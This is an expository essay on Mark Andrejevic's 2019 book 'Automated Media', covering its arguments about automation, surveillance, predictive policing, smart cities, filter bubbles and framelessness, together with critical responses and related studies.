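# Mark Andrejevic's "Automated Media" (2019): its argument and its reception

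## The book, its author and its main argument

*Automated Media* is a book of media theory by the scholar Mark Andrejevic. It examines what happens to human judgement and politics when software collects, sorts and acts on information about people with little human help. Andrejevic argues that this kind of automation takes over not only jobs but also deciding and communicating, on terms set by the systems' owners. Routledge published the book in October 2019 with a 2020 copyright date. It has 172 pages according to Monash University's record and 180 according to Routledge's page.

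Andrejevic was then Professor of Media Studies at Monash University in Australia, where he headed the Automated Society Working Group. According to his curriculum vitae (2014), he studied economics and journalism before taking a doctorate in media studies at the University of Colorado in 2001, and he taught at Fairfield, Iowa, Queensland and Pomona before Monash. He has written about surveillance since his first book, *Reality TV: The Work of Being Watched* (2004). In *iSpy* (2007) he turned to interactive media. Their promoters had promised two-way communication between rough equals, but as Gandy (2007) recounts in the review *Mark Andrejevic, iSpy*, Andrejevic found companies using interactivity to monitor and manage people. *Infoglut* (2013), which won a book award from the Association of Internet Researchers, dealt with the explosive growth in data. A reading group at Tampere University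 in Finland, Tolonen, Haara and colleagues, in *Subjektin katoamisen uhkakuvat* ("Threats of the Subject's Disappearance"), regard *Automated Media* as a natural continuation of *Infoglut* and trace its basic theses back to *iSpy*. The sequence makes sense, because companies that monitor people collect too much data, and something then has to deal with it.

The "digital enclosure", an idea from Andrejevic's earlier work, is especially relevant here. In *Surveillance in the Digital Enclosure* (2007) he used the term for interactive spaces that are open only to people who "freely" (his quotation marks) submit to detailed monitoring. The name recalls the fencing-off of common land in England, after which people who had worked the land could return to it only on the landowner's terms. An essay from the National Communication Association gives the example of someone working on a laptop near Fisherman's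 Wharf in San Francisco, inside Google's enclosure, who might receive an advertisement for a nearby seafood restaurant. Everything they do online there gives Google more information to sell to marketers. Andrejevic thought privacy was too narrow a complaint about this. He wrote in *Surveillance and Alienation in the Online Economy* (2011) that debates about privacy stand in for a discussion of "who controls the information infrastructure and for what ends".

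The British Library's catalogue record lists seven chapters. Routledge's page adds an eighth entry, "Conclusion", though Tolonen and colleagues also count seven.

1. *The Subject of Automation* presents the automation of information work as the successor to the automation of factory work, with the human person as its new target.
2. *The Bias of Automation* is about the tendencies that follow from choosing to automate at all, such as settling for correlation where people once looked for explanations.
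3. *Automated Culture* takes issue with the popular view that filter bubbles explain political division, and puts more weight on the conditions in which people now consume information.
4. *Pre-emption* deals with predictive policing and other attempts to stop an act before it happens.
5. *The Operational City* extends the analysis to "smart" cities, where commercial sensor networks both record what people do and adjust the surroundings to influence it.
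6. *Framelessness* examines the ambition to record the world in its entirety, from no particular point of view.
7. *Automating Desire* draws on psychoanalysis to ask what remains of a person whose wants a machine satisfies before the person feels them.

Svensson (2020), in *Automated media*, a review for the journal *MedieKultur*, quotes the book's definition of automated media (p. 29) as "communication and information technologies that rely on computerized processes", run by digital code, which shape how people produce, distribute and use information. Read literally, this definition includes word processors, but the examples on the same page, which Matthews (2022) quotes in *Review of Mark Andrejevic (2020). Automated Media*, narrow it: an algorithm that picks the items in a news feed or the next song, and a neural network that runs experiments to find out which advertisement a person is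 most likely to respond to. In each case, software makes a choice that an editor, a disc jockey or an advertising agent might once have made.

### From collecting data to acting on it

The argument begins with data collection. Phones, platforms and sensors automatically record what people do, and they produce so much information "that only automated systems can meaningfully organize it", as Andrejevic writes in the abstract of *The Subject of Automation*. Once machines organise the information, "the next logical step is toward automated response". Andrejevic calls this progression from collection to processing to response the "cascading" logic of automation. On a news feed, for example, the platform logs what each person reads, and software finds patterns in the logs and chooses the next item without an editor.

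A company that wants to use everything it collects has to automate the processing, because no staff could read the logs of a large platform. But it could also collect less, and Andrejevic draws on the sociologist James Beniger to explain why companies don't. Beniger described a "control revolution" in the industrial economy. Factories began to produce so many goods that moving them required steam transport, and coordinating the transport required the telegraph and later electronic systems. Advertising had to persuade people to buy the goods. Andrejevic thinks this revolution has reached a "reflexive stage", in which detailed information about consumers, some of it a by-product of their ordinary communication, flows back to manufacturers and advertisers, who use it to decide what to make and how to sell it. Every sale yields data that can inform the next one, so companies always have a reason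 to collect more, and Andrejevic describes the result as a self-stimulating spiral.

Andrejevic expects organisations that automate the processing of information to automate the response as well, because people are slow, unpredictable and sometimes unwilling. The second step doesn't have to follow the first, and plenty of organisations use software to sort job applications but leave the hiring to a manager. Once everything except the decision is automated, however, the decision is what slows the organisation down. Andrejevic uses the philosophical term "the subject" for the person as one who desires, judges and speaks, and who is never fully known even to themselves. The book opens with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's plan to recreate his dead father as an AI, which Andrejevic takes as an attempt to build a person without that gap in self-knowledge. Subjects can hold things up in all their roles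 in the economy and the state, whether as consumers, workers, voters, protesters, victims of crime or threats to security. He points out that promoters of self-driving cars already describe unpredictable human behaviour as a stubborn obstacle.

Andrejevic explains well why a company would want to remove the human decision. His explanation doesn't show that the company would succeed, and some reviewers found his cascade of automation too deterministic.

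### Social de-skilling

Andrejevic argues that before a machine can take over a task, people have to detach the task from the motives and relationships around it. His simplest example is chess. Commentators can treat a computer's victory as a measure of intelligence only because they have set aside inventing the game, enjoying it, wanting to win, and perhaps letting someone else win. That leaves the calculation of moves, which a machine does very well.

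He takes the model for this from the factory and from Harry Braverman's work on the degradation of labour. Long before robots replaced craftsmen, employers had begun breaking craft work into standard, repetitive motions, which lowered costs and separated planning from execution. The job that the robots took over was therefore already mechanical. Andrejevic uses a Marxist distinction to explain how employers gained that much control. People who wove or sewed at home were paid by the piece because nobody could watch their hours. Once they worked together in a factory, an employer could supervise them and pay by the hour. In what Marxists call "real subsumption", the employer then reorganises the work itself, down to the worker's posture and movements, as happened on the assembly line. Andrejevic suggests that automated data collection promises to perfect this process.

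Andrejevic uses "social de-skilling" for the parallel process in communication, in which people lose shared practices of judging and communicating as they hand these over to automated systems. His example from universities is course software that links to readings, gives quizzes and calculates grades, but requires teachers to arrange their teaching in standard units. Plagiarism detection already relies on algorithmic sorting, and he expects the platforms to demand more "preprocessing" from instructors and to gather more data about students. Online forms for college places, jobs and health care similarly make applicants break their circumstances into fields that a bureaucratic system can process. Short social media posts suit sentiment analysis, the automatic scoring of a text's mood, far better than essays or letters do. No single one of these changes hands a decision to a machine, but Andrejevic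 writes that together they "come to feel like steps on the path to automation".

Andrejevic worries that some things are lost when they are broken into parts. A teacher's view of a student may be more than the sum of quiz scores, and a letter has an argument running through it that a single scored sentence lacks. His political worry is that leaving the sorting to machines makes it easier for people to overlook how much they depend on one another. He argues that this dependence, and the recognition of it, lets them form common interests.

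These examples are good evidence of standardisation but much weaker evidence of lost skill. Showing lost skill would require comparing how teachers or administrators made judgements before and after the software was introduced. Andrejevic acknowledges that the process is "not uniform across professions and practices". He also gives two accounts of its timing. In the opening pages, he writes that stripping information practices of their social character paves the way for automation, but in the chapter's abstract he describes de-skilling as the result of the cascade. The two accounts are consistent if the process is a loop, in which standard forms make automation possible and automation then gives people fewer occasions to practise judgement. Such a loop would also explain how people could lose the skill without anyone deciding to give it up.

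### Whose priorities

The argument so far would apply to a public library as much as to Google, but it becomes more political when it turns to ownership. On page 18, in a passage that Matthews quotes, Andrejevic rejects the old hope that machines will set people free, describing "automation not as liberation but as total control." As an example of that hope, Matthews recalls John Maynard Keynes's 1930 forecast of a working week of no more than fifteen hours, with the rest of the time for leisure and culture. Andrejevic argues that instead of freeing people to fish or philosophise, the machines will do both themselves, following the priorities of whoever owns and controls the infrastructure.

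The steps behind that sentence differ in strength. Andrejevic presents two as necessary: only machines can organise what machines collect, and information practices "need to be de-socialized" before machines can take them over. He calls automated response a "logical" next step, which leaves room for an organisation to stop short of it. Standard formats, he writes, "run the danger of" eroding judgement. The systems are privately owned at present, but a different owner could in principle set different priorities. On page 160, Andrejevic describes his examples as "tendencies and trajectories", many of which "head in logically impossible directions". He quotes this passage in *A Response to Jill Walker Rettberg* (2020), his answer to a critical review. One such direction is the attempt to capture all information about everything, all the time. If that can never succeed, the "total control" of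 page 18 is best read as the direction in which the systems develop, though the flat wording there makes this hard to see.

### Two meanings of "bias"

Andrejevic calls these tendencies the "bias of automation". He takes this sense of "bias" from Harold Innis, the Canadian economic historian who wrote *The Bias of Communication*. Innis held that a medium favours some kinds of social organisation over others. Stone is durable and hard to move, so it suits institutions meant to last, while papyrus is light and suits the government of distant territory. Andrejevic applies this idea to automation, arguing that the very choice to use a particular media technology in a particular social setting can favour certain ways of proceeding. In most writing about algorithms, "bias" instead means unfairness, where a system systematically favours or disadvantages particular groups. Andrejevic says that the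 evidence of such unfairness is alarming and that critical work on it is well developed and crucially important.

He explains the difference with markets. Market transactions are biased towards the kinds of value that people can put a number on, and that holds even when nobody suffers discrimination. They may also discriminate. The two kinds of bias often occur together, but removing one leaves the other in place. Suppose a company corrected its hiring software until it treated every group fairly. It would still be choosing people by correlation, without anyone having formed a view of them. The correction might even strengthen the bias of automation, because the usual answer to an inaccurate system, as Andrejevic observes, is to train it on more data. This seems the best reason for giving the bias of automation a book of its own. A critic who looks only for unfairness has no objection left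 once the software is fair. (The distinction later became one of the two main points in his quarrel with Rettberg; the other was framelessness, the last of the tendencies listed below.)

Svensson reports how page 30 fills in the idea. Andrejevic describes there a "post-social" bias, an attempt to displace social processes, in which correlation takes the place of comprehension and efficiency wins out over other values. The book follows this bias through four more specific tendencies:

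- **Pre-emption** is acting on a predicted event before it happens, without addressing its causes.
- **Operationalism** is the preference for triggering an action over explaining, representing or warning.
- **Environmentality**, a term from the philosopher Michel Foucault, means governing people by altering their surroundings instead of training them to govern themselves.
- **Framelessness** is the impossible ambition to capture everything, with no selection and no point of view.

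Summaries of the book tend to give only three, and they disagree about which. Routledge's description leaves out environmentality. Svensson begins with the publisher's three, but when he comes to page 18 he lists pre-emption, operationalism and environmentality, leaving out framelessness. *Automating Surveillance*, a 2019 journal article in which Andrejevic tried out much of the same vocabulary, lists operationalism, environmentality and framelessness. The article also discusses pre-emption, but as the promised replacement for deterrence under comprehensive data collection, while the other three terms describe the surveillance that results.

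## Surveillance that acts in advance: pre-emption, operationalism and environmentality

Andrejevic explains pre-emption by contrasting it with an older kind of surveillance, which he models on the panopticon. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed this prison in the late eighteenth century, with cells in a ring around a central tower. An inspector in the tower can see into every cell, but the inmates can't see the inspector, so they never know whether anyone is watching. It is safest for them to behave all the time. In *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault took the design as a model of how modern institutions govern people. People who know that someone may be watching come to apply the rules to themselves, a process he called discipline.

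Discipline depends on a visible symbol. Andrejevic (2017) points out in *To Preempt a Thief* that the panopticon's inmates must always be able to see the tower, because it reminds them of the inspector. Shopping malls get the same effect from smoked plastic domes on the ceiling, and police have slowed traffic with an empty patrol car and a mannequin in uniform. The mannequin works only for a while, he notes, presumably because drivers learn that no officer is watching.

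Tolonen and colleagues illustrate this model with a driver who slows down on seeing a sign for a speed camera. The sign works even if the camera is broken, as long as the driver notices it, believes it and minds paying a fine. By contrast, a car that reads the limit from a digital map and cannot go any faster stays within the limit even if its driver doesn't know the limit, care about fines or notice the sensor. In *Automating Surveillance*, Andrejevic similarly thinks self-driving cars will probably end speeding and running red lights. He grants that such changes will bring many benefits, along with more centralised control.

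The two models need very different amounts of surveillance. Bentham wanted as little as possible, and one sign can slow all the traffic on a road. The speed limiter has to track every car on every street, and if a car speeds down an unmapped lane, the obvious remedy is a better map. Organisations that look for patterns have a further reason to collect everything. Andrejevic cites Gus Hunt, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, who argued that nobody can tell how valuable a piece of information is until it connects with a later one. The limiter also has to intervene on every journey, whereas a driver who has absorbed the rule slows down even without a sign. That driver can also decide to break the rule, for example to get someone to hospital.

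To explain why the authorities would give up a method as cheap as Bentham's, Andrejevic borrows an argument from Elayne Rapping, who wrote about the American reality show *Cops*. Its suspects misbehave in front of a television crew, and Rapping argued that the show presented criminals as too irrational to absorb any norm, much like the popular image of the terrorist. A watchtower would be useless against such people, so the police would have to spot the act in time to stop it. This is evidence about how television portrays criminals, and many real drivers do slow down for cameras. The portrayal could still influence what police departments buy.

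Andrejevic writes in the abstract of *Automating Surveillance* that the new forms of monitoring "do not displace other forms of surveillance", and in 2017 he allowed that total monitoring might itself lead some people to discipline themselves. A city full of warning signs therefore doesn't contradict his theory. But the concession makes the theory harder to test, because the same camera or patrol can fit both the old model and the new one at once.

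### Telling the three concepts apart

Pre-emption stops an act just before it happens and leaves its causes in place. A city that opens youth clubs because bored teenagers break into houses is trying to prevent burglary. Long sentences deter burglars by making them afraid of getting caught. Police pre-empt a burglary when they use a forecast to wait in the right street at the right hour. They will have to come back next week, because whatever led to the burglary is still there.

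Andrejevic's starkest example of indifference to causes is an exchange from January 2015, when the journalist Amy Goodman asked Senator Barbara Boxer about military action against Islamic State and whether it might make sense to address what had given rise to the group. Boxer answered that she would leave the root causes to Goodman, and that as a senator whose people were under threat she would act. Andrejevic objects that Boxer treated explanation and diplomacy as "doing nothing". If a politician can reason this way without computers or data, automation can't be the only source of pre-emption. But automation may make the attitude easier to maintain, because a forecast gives officials something to act on every day.

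Operationalism concerns what a system does with its information. Andrejevic takes the idea from the filmmaker Harun Farocki, who wrote about images that are "part of an operation", such as those a missile uses to steer. These images can function without anyone looking at them. In the same way, a camera that locks a door automatically doesn't need a guard to interpret its pictures. Software can correlate the words in people's emails with what they later buy, and a company can act on the result without knowing what any email means.

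Environmentality is control applied through people's surroundings. Foucault sketched the idea in his late lectures, and Andrejevic draws on Jennifer Gabrys, who used it to describe smart cities. The "nudge" school of economics takes a similar approach. A canteen manager who puts the fruit at eye level needs to know how customers respond to the layout, but doesn't have to persuade anyone that fruit is healthy.

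Pre-emption, operationalism and environmentality can each occur without the others. A speed bump is environmental because it alters the road, but it involves no prediction. A sprinkler is operational because it puts water on a fire without waiting for anyone to assess it, but it isn't pre-emptive, since the fire has already started. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail because of what the defendant might do next acts pre-emptively, but does so by deliberating and giving reasons. The speed limiter is operational and environmental, but pre-emptive only in a loose sense, because it needs no forecast about the driver. A car that would not start because a system predicted, from its owner's record, speeding that night would combine all three.

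### Predictive policing

Andrejevic applied these ideas to the police in *To Preempt a Thief* and again in the book's fourth chapter. Both use the phrase "temporality of the future-present" (p. 80 of the book, quoted by Svensson) for a preoccupation with predicted events that makes a future crime a present concern. In the standard success story, from Santa Cruz, California, an officer was eating lunch in a downtown car park because the software had listed it for that shift, saw two women trying to break into cars, and arrested them. As Matthews summarises the chapter, police no longer ask why a crime happens, only when and where, and they ignore possible causes such as structural inequality.

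PredPol, a commercial program that Los Angeles tested, forecasts crime with little reference to why people commit it. Its developers borrowed a model of earthquake aftershocks, known as a self-exciting point process. Each place has a background rate of crime, and every new crime raises the expected rate nearby, whoever committed it. The effect then fades over time. Jeff Brantingham, an anthropologist who helped develop the program, said that "in a sense, crime is just a physical process". Andrejevic replies that people, unlike billiard balls, are conscious. This is a fair response to Brantingham's remark, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong, since conscious people also have habits.

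HunchLab, a rival program, added data on the locations of bars and churches, the schedules of home games and the phases of the moon. Its analysis showed that aggravated assaults in Chicago were less frequent on windier days and that car thefts in Philadelphia were more frequent near schools. Since the aim is to send patrols, nobody has to find out why these patterns occur. But the reason would matter to a police chief planning for next year. If assaults fall because wind keeps people indoors, the pattern could change once the city's nightlife moves indoors.

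The researchers behind PredPol reported in 2015 that patrols following the model led to 4.3 fewer crimes a week, or 7.4%, than the police would have expected without those patrols. When human analysts chose the areas, the reduction was about two a week in each division. The researchers were assessing their own program, and both reductions were measured against an estimate of how many crimes would otherwise have happened. Even if the figures are right, they fit Andrejevic's theory less well than the Santa Cruz arrest does. The program chose where the police patrolled, but the sight of a patrol car may have deterred offenders, as Bentham would have wished.

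Chicago's "heat list" is another mixed case. An algorithm used arrest records and social contacts to list the roughly 400 people it rated most likely to be involved in violent crime. An officer visited 22-year-old Robert McDaniel at home and warned him to stay out of trouble because the police were watching. Andrejevic recognises that this is discipline combined with prediction, since the warning only works if McDaniel changes his behaviour. He regards programs that search a whole population for patterns, without naming suspects in advance, as the purer form of the new model.

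His evidence that police have turned away from the causes of crime is weaker. He cites a federal grant programme for community crime prevention, whose funding fell after the September 2001 attacks. In 2004 the government replaced it with a programme focused on equipment and training. He summarises the change as midnight basketball giving way to the database. But one change in federal funding can't establish a general trend, and a city could in principle fund both community prevention and databases.

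### The sensor-equipped city

In the book's fifth chapter, Andrejevic turns from patrol cars to public space. He writes that once a company has installed its own sensor networks, "public space can be equipped with an overlay of privatization" (p. 94, quoted by Matthews). The land can stay public while the company owns the sensors and the data. A park then becomes something like the digital enclosure of his earlier work, which people enter by submitting to monitoring. Tolonen and colleagues add that people in such spaces don't notice that anyone is observing or steering them. A shopper is less likely to object to an app that quietly suggests another route than to a guard who blocks the way.

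In *Automating Surveillance*, Andrejevic discusses a real plan of this kind, Google's project in Toronto. Reviewers of *Automated Media* don't mention Toronto among the book's examples. In October 2017 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, began planning a district on the city's waterfront with a public corporation, Waterfront Toronto. According to a paper by Tierney for the Association of Collegiate Schools of Architecture, sensors would gather data about citizens around the clock, and software would analyse it and automatically inform decisions about future city services. Tierney called this an "operational city", a term Andrejevic also uses. A critic whom Andrejevic quotes contrasted choosing to install Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, at home with living in a city whose streets, bridges and parks are Alexa.

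The planning was also opaque. According to *Urbanism Under Google*, an analysis published by the German Marshall Fund, many of the project's most consequential features stayed hidden for the first 18 months, and basic questions about the use of public space went unanswered. This supports Andrejevic's worry about private control, although the secrecy was in the negotiations and didn't depend on any sensor.

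The district never opened. Alphabet, the parent company, pulled Sidewalk Labs out of the project in 2020 (Carr and Hesse, 2020, *Sidewalk Labs closed down*). The company blamed economic uncertainty during the pandemic. *Can a Smart City Exist as Commons?*, a chapter that Cambridge University Press published online in 2023, attributes the failure to the project leaders' preference for Alphabet's profits over other objectives and calls it inevitable, though with the benefit of hindsight. The two explanations are compatible, and on both, commercial priorities helped to end the project. Andrejevic expects the same priorities to spread sensors through cities, so the profit motive can't by itself guarantee the outcome he fears.

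### Parcels and smart speakers

In the market, unlike in policing, those who use pre-emption want the predicted event to happen. The book's example is Amazon sending people goods they haven't ordered. Matthews quotes a sentence from page 9 in which automation maps possible futures "so objectionable ones can be foreclosed and the desirable ones selected", which covers both the police trying to prevent a burglary and Amazon selecting a purchase.

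The idea comes from a patent that Amazon obtained in 2013. Poechhacker and Nyckel, in *Logistics of Probability*, explain that the company would ship packages according to how likely an order is, and they argue that the method takes certain structures of desire for granted. In the main version, the company sends a parcel towards an area where an order is likely and adds the address on the way. This is less dramatic than the book's example, because Amazon would be predicting what a district will buy and a customer would still have to place the order. The patent also doesn't show that Amazon uses the method. The forecast replaces the customer's decision only when the parcel arrives unrequested, which is the case Andrejevic cares about.

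Smart speakers are a better example of operationalism than of pre-emption, since they mostly wait for a command. Andrejevic discusses them in *Automating Surveillance* and in a talk at Melbourne Law School in August 2018. The notice for the talk, Liquid Architecture's *Operational Listening* (2018), groups smart speakers with gunshot sensors and workplace monitors as forms of "operationalized" listening. A gunshot sensor can register a bang and alert the police without anyone hearing the sound. A smart speaker likewise turns a sound into an action, such as playing a song or adding milk to a shopping list.

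People seem to find it hard to imagine a device that listens with nobody behind it. Atalaia and Gunderson (2025), in *Alexa’s Monstrous Agency*, compared three of Amazon's Super Bowl advertisements with six popular horror stories about Alexa from an online forum. In two of the stories extraterrestrials control the device, and in another a murderer's acts haunt the narrator through it. Because the stories came from a horror forum, they can't show how most owners feel. But they fit a suggestion Andrejevic made in 2017 about why the FBI's attempt to get into one dead gunman's iPhone seemed to provoke a stronger public response than Edward Snowden's revelations about bulk collection. He suggested that people picture a particular person reading about their lives, while data miners look for patterns and correlations.

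The stories also complicate the contrast with the panopticon. A smart speaker on a kitchen counter is visible and lights up when it responds, and people who worry about it may lower their voices or unplug it. It affects them rather as Bentham's tower was meant to affect prisoners, regardless of what Amazon does with the sound.

### When predictions fail

Svensson complains that the systems in the book always seem to work perfectly. Andrejevic answers that kind of objection in his reply to Rettberg, where he argues that a fantasy can have real consequences without being true. Even a faulty system prompts calls for more data. Real Life's *Outside the tower* (2019), an essay on *Automating Surveillance*, draws the same conclusion about bad recommendations and badly targeted advertisements. People laugh at them, but each mistake becomes a reason to collect more data.

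If this is right, a wrong forecast doesn't count against Andrejevic, because he never claimed that the forecasts were accurate. This risks making his argument impossible to refute, since an accurate system would confirm his fear of control and an inaccurate one would confirm his fear of endless collection. But he also makes a claim about how organisations behave, which would be weakened if they often responded to failure or criticism by collecting less data or giving the system up.

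Santa Cruz banned predictive policing in 2020, after criticism that it could reinforce racial bias. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol the same year, citing costs, and Chicago had by then retired its heat list. These decisions show that a city council can choose a response other than "more data", but they don't show that the police lost interest in data, since a department can drop one program and buy another.

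Amazon has moved in the direction Andrejevic would predict. In March 2025 it withdrew a setting that had let owners of some Echo speakers have their commands processed on the device, and began sending those recordings to its servers. Amazon said its new AI features needed the computing power of its cloud. Owners could still ask the company not to keep the recordings. The change came from a new product that required more data, not from a failure of the setting, so it is closer to Andrejevic's cascade than to his account of error.

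It probably also matters who is harmed by a mistake. Amazon would lose money on a parcel that nobody wants, so it has a reason to stop if its forecasts are poor. When police go to the wrong door because of a forecast, the person who opens it suffers most of the harm. The department has less reason of its own to notice the error, so pressure to stop has to come from residents, courts or elected officials.

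## Automated culture, framelessness and the human subject

Predictive policing and smart cities act on people from outside, but the third, sixth and seventh chapters of *Automated Media* are about how automation affects people's own judgement: how they weigh other views, decide what matters and find out what they want.

### Filter bubbles and the loss of judgement

Chapter 3 takes up the popular explanation that people are politically divided because they see too few opposing views. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned in *Republic.com* (2001) that people who could choose all their own news would avoid opposing views, and that people who discuss politics only with those who agree with them tend to become more extreme. Eli Pariser, an internet activist, argued in *The Filter Bubble* (2011) that software now chooses for them. Platforms use each click to select more of the same, so users may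 not know what they are missing. Pariser noticed that conservative friends had vanished from his Facebook feed because he clicked more often on links from liberal ones. If this explanation is right, the obvious remedy is a more varied feed.

Tolonen and colleagues report two objections that Andrejevic makes to Pariser. Andrejevic doubts that people online see more uniform content than they used to, given how much content there is. He also argues that varied content wouldn't guarantee that anyone could discuss politics constructively, or would want to. Someone can read an opposing article just to find things to mock. The second objection would hold even if Pariser were right about the feeds.

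Andrejevic draws on Immanuel Kant and Hannah Arendt to describe the missing ability. Kant advised people to think from the standpoint of everyone else, and Arendt made this "enlarged mentality" the basis of political judgement. Daus (2024) explains that, for Arendt, a person imagines a general standpoint of distinct yet equal perspectives and tests their own judgement against it. If a council wants to close a street to cars, for example, a resident who would like some quiet has to consider how the closure looks to a shopkeeper and a bus passenger, and whether she could defend it to them. She may still favour it, since Arendt wasn't asking her to share the shopkeeper's feelings or adopt the majority's opinion.

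Commercial platforms give people little reason to do this. According to Tolonen and colleagues, Andrejevic thinks they offer users two main roles: a consumer for advertisers to target, or a brand that markets its own beliefs like products. The Finnish reviewers render his term for the result as "idiotic individuality", which probably alludes to the ancient Greek word for a private person who took no part in public affairs. Matthews adds that self-interested users who argue produce more content, and so more profit. Platforms also count followers, and a passage on Philosophy News suggests, following Arendt, that people who care about status may judge a political event by how it affects their own. A more varied feed would not change any of these conditions.

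Reviewers disagree about how much of the filter-bubble thesis Andrejevic accepts. Tolonen and colleagues have him calling the focus on content misleading and narrow. Matthews finds him sympathetic to the popular explanation, though he goes beyond it. Svensson reports that he uses filter bubbles as an example of people losing the possibility of hearing each other's arguments. These accounts fit together if hearing an argument takes more than having it on the screen. Andrejevic can then agree that people listen less to their opponents while denying that a narrower supply of content is the main cause. The pages Svensson cites support this reading: page 45 places automated curation within a wider handover of social processes to machines, and page 68 predicts the loss of the practices on which judgement relies. (Matthews also connects the chapter with anti-vaccination stories during the Covid-19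 pandemic, but the book came out before the pandemic began.)

Longo (2025), in *Algorithmically mediated judgment*, uses Arendt to reach a different conclusion, that algorithms mediate the relations with the world in which people form judgements rather than eliminating human judgement. Andrejevic accepts part of this. Matthews reports him saying that people have always relied on editors, teachers and disc jockeys to select for them, so he needs to explain why handing the job to software is worse. One possible answer is that an editor can give a reader reasons for a choice, and the reader can argue back.

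### Experiments with feeds

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, came close to testing whether better content is enough. They studied 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American presidential election, using a browser extension to change what some of them saw. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking. For another group, the extension added posts from 95 credible and politically diverse news sources, up to 15% of the feed. The other four rankings favoured posts that might bridge political divides, such as those that showed compassion or curiosity, or those in which liberals took a stereotypically conservative view.

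Across the five rankings, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no significant effect on empathy between the two sides. They also found no significant effect on news knowledge, even in the group that received extra news.

So the content of a feed can change people's feelings a little, which Andrejevic's emphasis on conditions makes easy to overlook. But feeling slightly warmer towards the other party is very different from testing an opinion against theirs. The empathy result doesn't directly support Andrejevic, because Arendt distinguished enlarged thinking from empathy, and an empathy score doesn't measure enlarged thinking. The experiment also didn't change the conditions he blames most, because everyone stayed on the same commercial platforms, with the same likes and followers.

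One of the rankings would probably have worried Andrejevic. It used a language model to pick political posts that the model rated as valuable to both average Republicans and average Democrats. Kant recommended imagining how something looks to the other side, and here software did that for the user.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger reason to care about content. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions to the right. For example, it made them 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers think this is partly because users kept following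 conservative activists they had followed under the algorithm. Neither switch changed party allegiance or hostility between the parties.

The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts even for Democrats, from 5.4% to 9.3%, which doesn't look much like a filter bubble. Yet the change in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure. Andrejevic would expect Democrats to be unmoved by a few more posts from the other side. He would have more trouble explaining the people who did change their minds, since a theory that puts content second doesn't predict that. His argument about ownership fits these results better, because X's owner controls the ranking, and the ranking affected what people thought about a war.

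### Why nobody can record everything

A company or government that doesn't trust people to judge what matters may be drawn to framelessness, the ambition to capture everything. Andrejevic had already written a chapter on it, *"Framelessness", or the cultural logic of big data* (2018). In *Automated Media* he introduces it with Jorge Luis Borges's story of an empire whose mapmakers drew a map that matched the empire point for point and was just as large, which later generations found useless. In a passage Matthews quotes, Andrejevic compares such a map to "a story that tries to tell everything all at once" (p. 113), which is not a story. Someone describing a holiday, for example, has to leave out nearly all of it, because a full account would take as long as the holiday.

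Andrejevic makes a similar point about memory. He writes on page 34 that people are "creatures of narrative", who can give an account of themselves only because their memories have gaps. Data Smart Schools' *Data-driven schools*, a blog post that applies the book to teaching, mentions another Borges character, Funes, who cannot forget. Borges wrote that to think is "to forget differences", and Funes's complete knowledge paralyses him.

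These examples show that a complete record would be useless to a human reader, but a computer could find one street on Borges's map in a moment. Andrejevic therefore needs a different argument for computers, based on relevance. As Svensson explains it, citing the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a system that settles in advance how to respond to every eventuality must either store an infinite amount of data, which is impossible, or leave some out. If it leaves some out, someone has to decide what is relevant before knowing what will happen. A hospital, for example, records its patients' temperatures and not the colour of their clothes, but the colour would become relevant if a toxic dye made people ill.

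Dreyfus was writing in 1972 about programs that followed explicit rules. The argument is weaker against a program that learns from examples, which can learn that clothing matters without being given a rule, but only if the hospital recorded the clothing. Andrejevic also makes a bolder claim, which the practical argument does not need. On page 101, which he quotes in his reply to Rettberg, he raises the possibility of "irreducible uncertainties and gaps in reality" itself, so that even perfect sensors would miss something.

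A record can also contain every detail of an event and still fail to show what was going on. Andrejevic draws on the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who used "frame" for the signals that show people how to take a message. When one monkey nips another in play, both understand that the nip is not an attack. Matthews gives the example of a satirical article, which readers would take differently if it appeared in an academic book. More data about the setting would help software tell satire from news, and play from fighting. But the setting is open to interpretation too, and friends sometimes disagree about whether a remark was a joke.

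The chapter connects this ambition with virtual and augmented reality. A photograph has an edge, which reminds viewers that someone chose what to include. In a virtual-reality headset the edge disappears, because the viewer can look in any direction. Andrejevic describes the fantasy as a "view from everywhere -- or nowhere" (p. 114). Someone still decided where to put the camera, but viewers may forget that more easily when they can't see an edge.

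Andrejevic sees the same demand for completeness in conspiracy theory as in the use of sensors. On page 122 he writes that conspiracy theory leaves a choice between "an impossible standard of completeness" and gut instinct. Every account of an event omits something, so judgement requires deciding that an incomplete account is good enough. But a doubter can always point to what is missing, and if only a complete account will do, all accounts fail equally and people believe whichever one feels right.

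It also means deciding whom to trust. The book's opening pages describe the hope that people can stop relying on testimony and go "directly to the data record". *Against Digital Worldlessness*, an essay on Arendt and big data, quotes her contrary view that factual truth "is established by witnesses and depends upon testimony". Even when a camera records a shooting, someone has to vouch for the footage, and people still argue about what it shows.

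An incomplete or mistaken record can still be useful to whoever owns it. Andrejevic gives the example of emotion detection in his reply to Rettberg, who read him as believing in total capture. Software might label a shopper's expression "sad" when the shopper is only tired. An advertiser who knows that people with this label buy more chocolate can still use it, as long as it predicts the purchase. The error would matter a great deal if an employer used the same software to decide who was fit to work, and the mislabeled person might have no way to correct it.

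### Automating desire

The final chapter applies this reasoning to what people want. Its premise appears in the book's opening example, Ray Kurzweil's plan to recreate his dead father. Kurzweil is collecting information about him and expects machine learning to turn it into someone he can talk to. He has said the result would be "more like my father than my father would be".

Andrejevic takes seriously the odd idea that a model could be "more like" Kurzweil's father than the man himself. Such a model would have to be more consistent than the father was, and perhaps closer to the person he wished to be. But in psychoanalysis, the unconscious keeps people from fully knowing themselves, and they contradict themselves and fall short of their own ideals. If these gaps and inconsistencies are part of what makes someone a subject, removing them destroys the subject, and Kurzweil could end up with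 a very convincing character who was not one.

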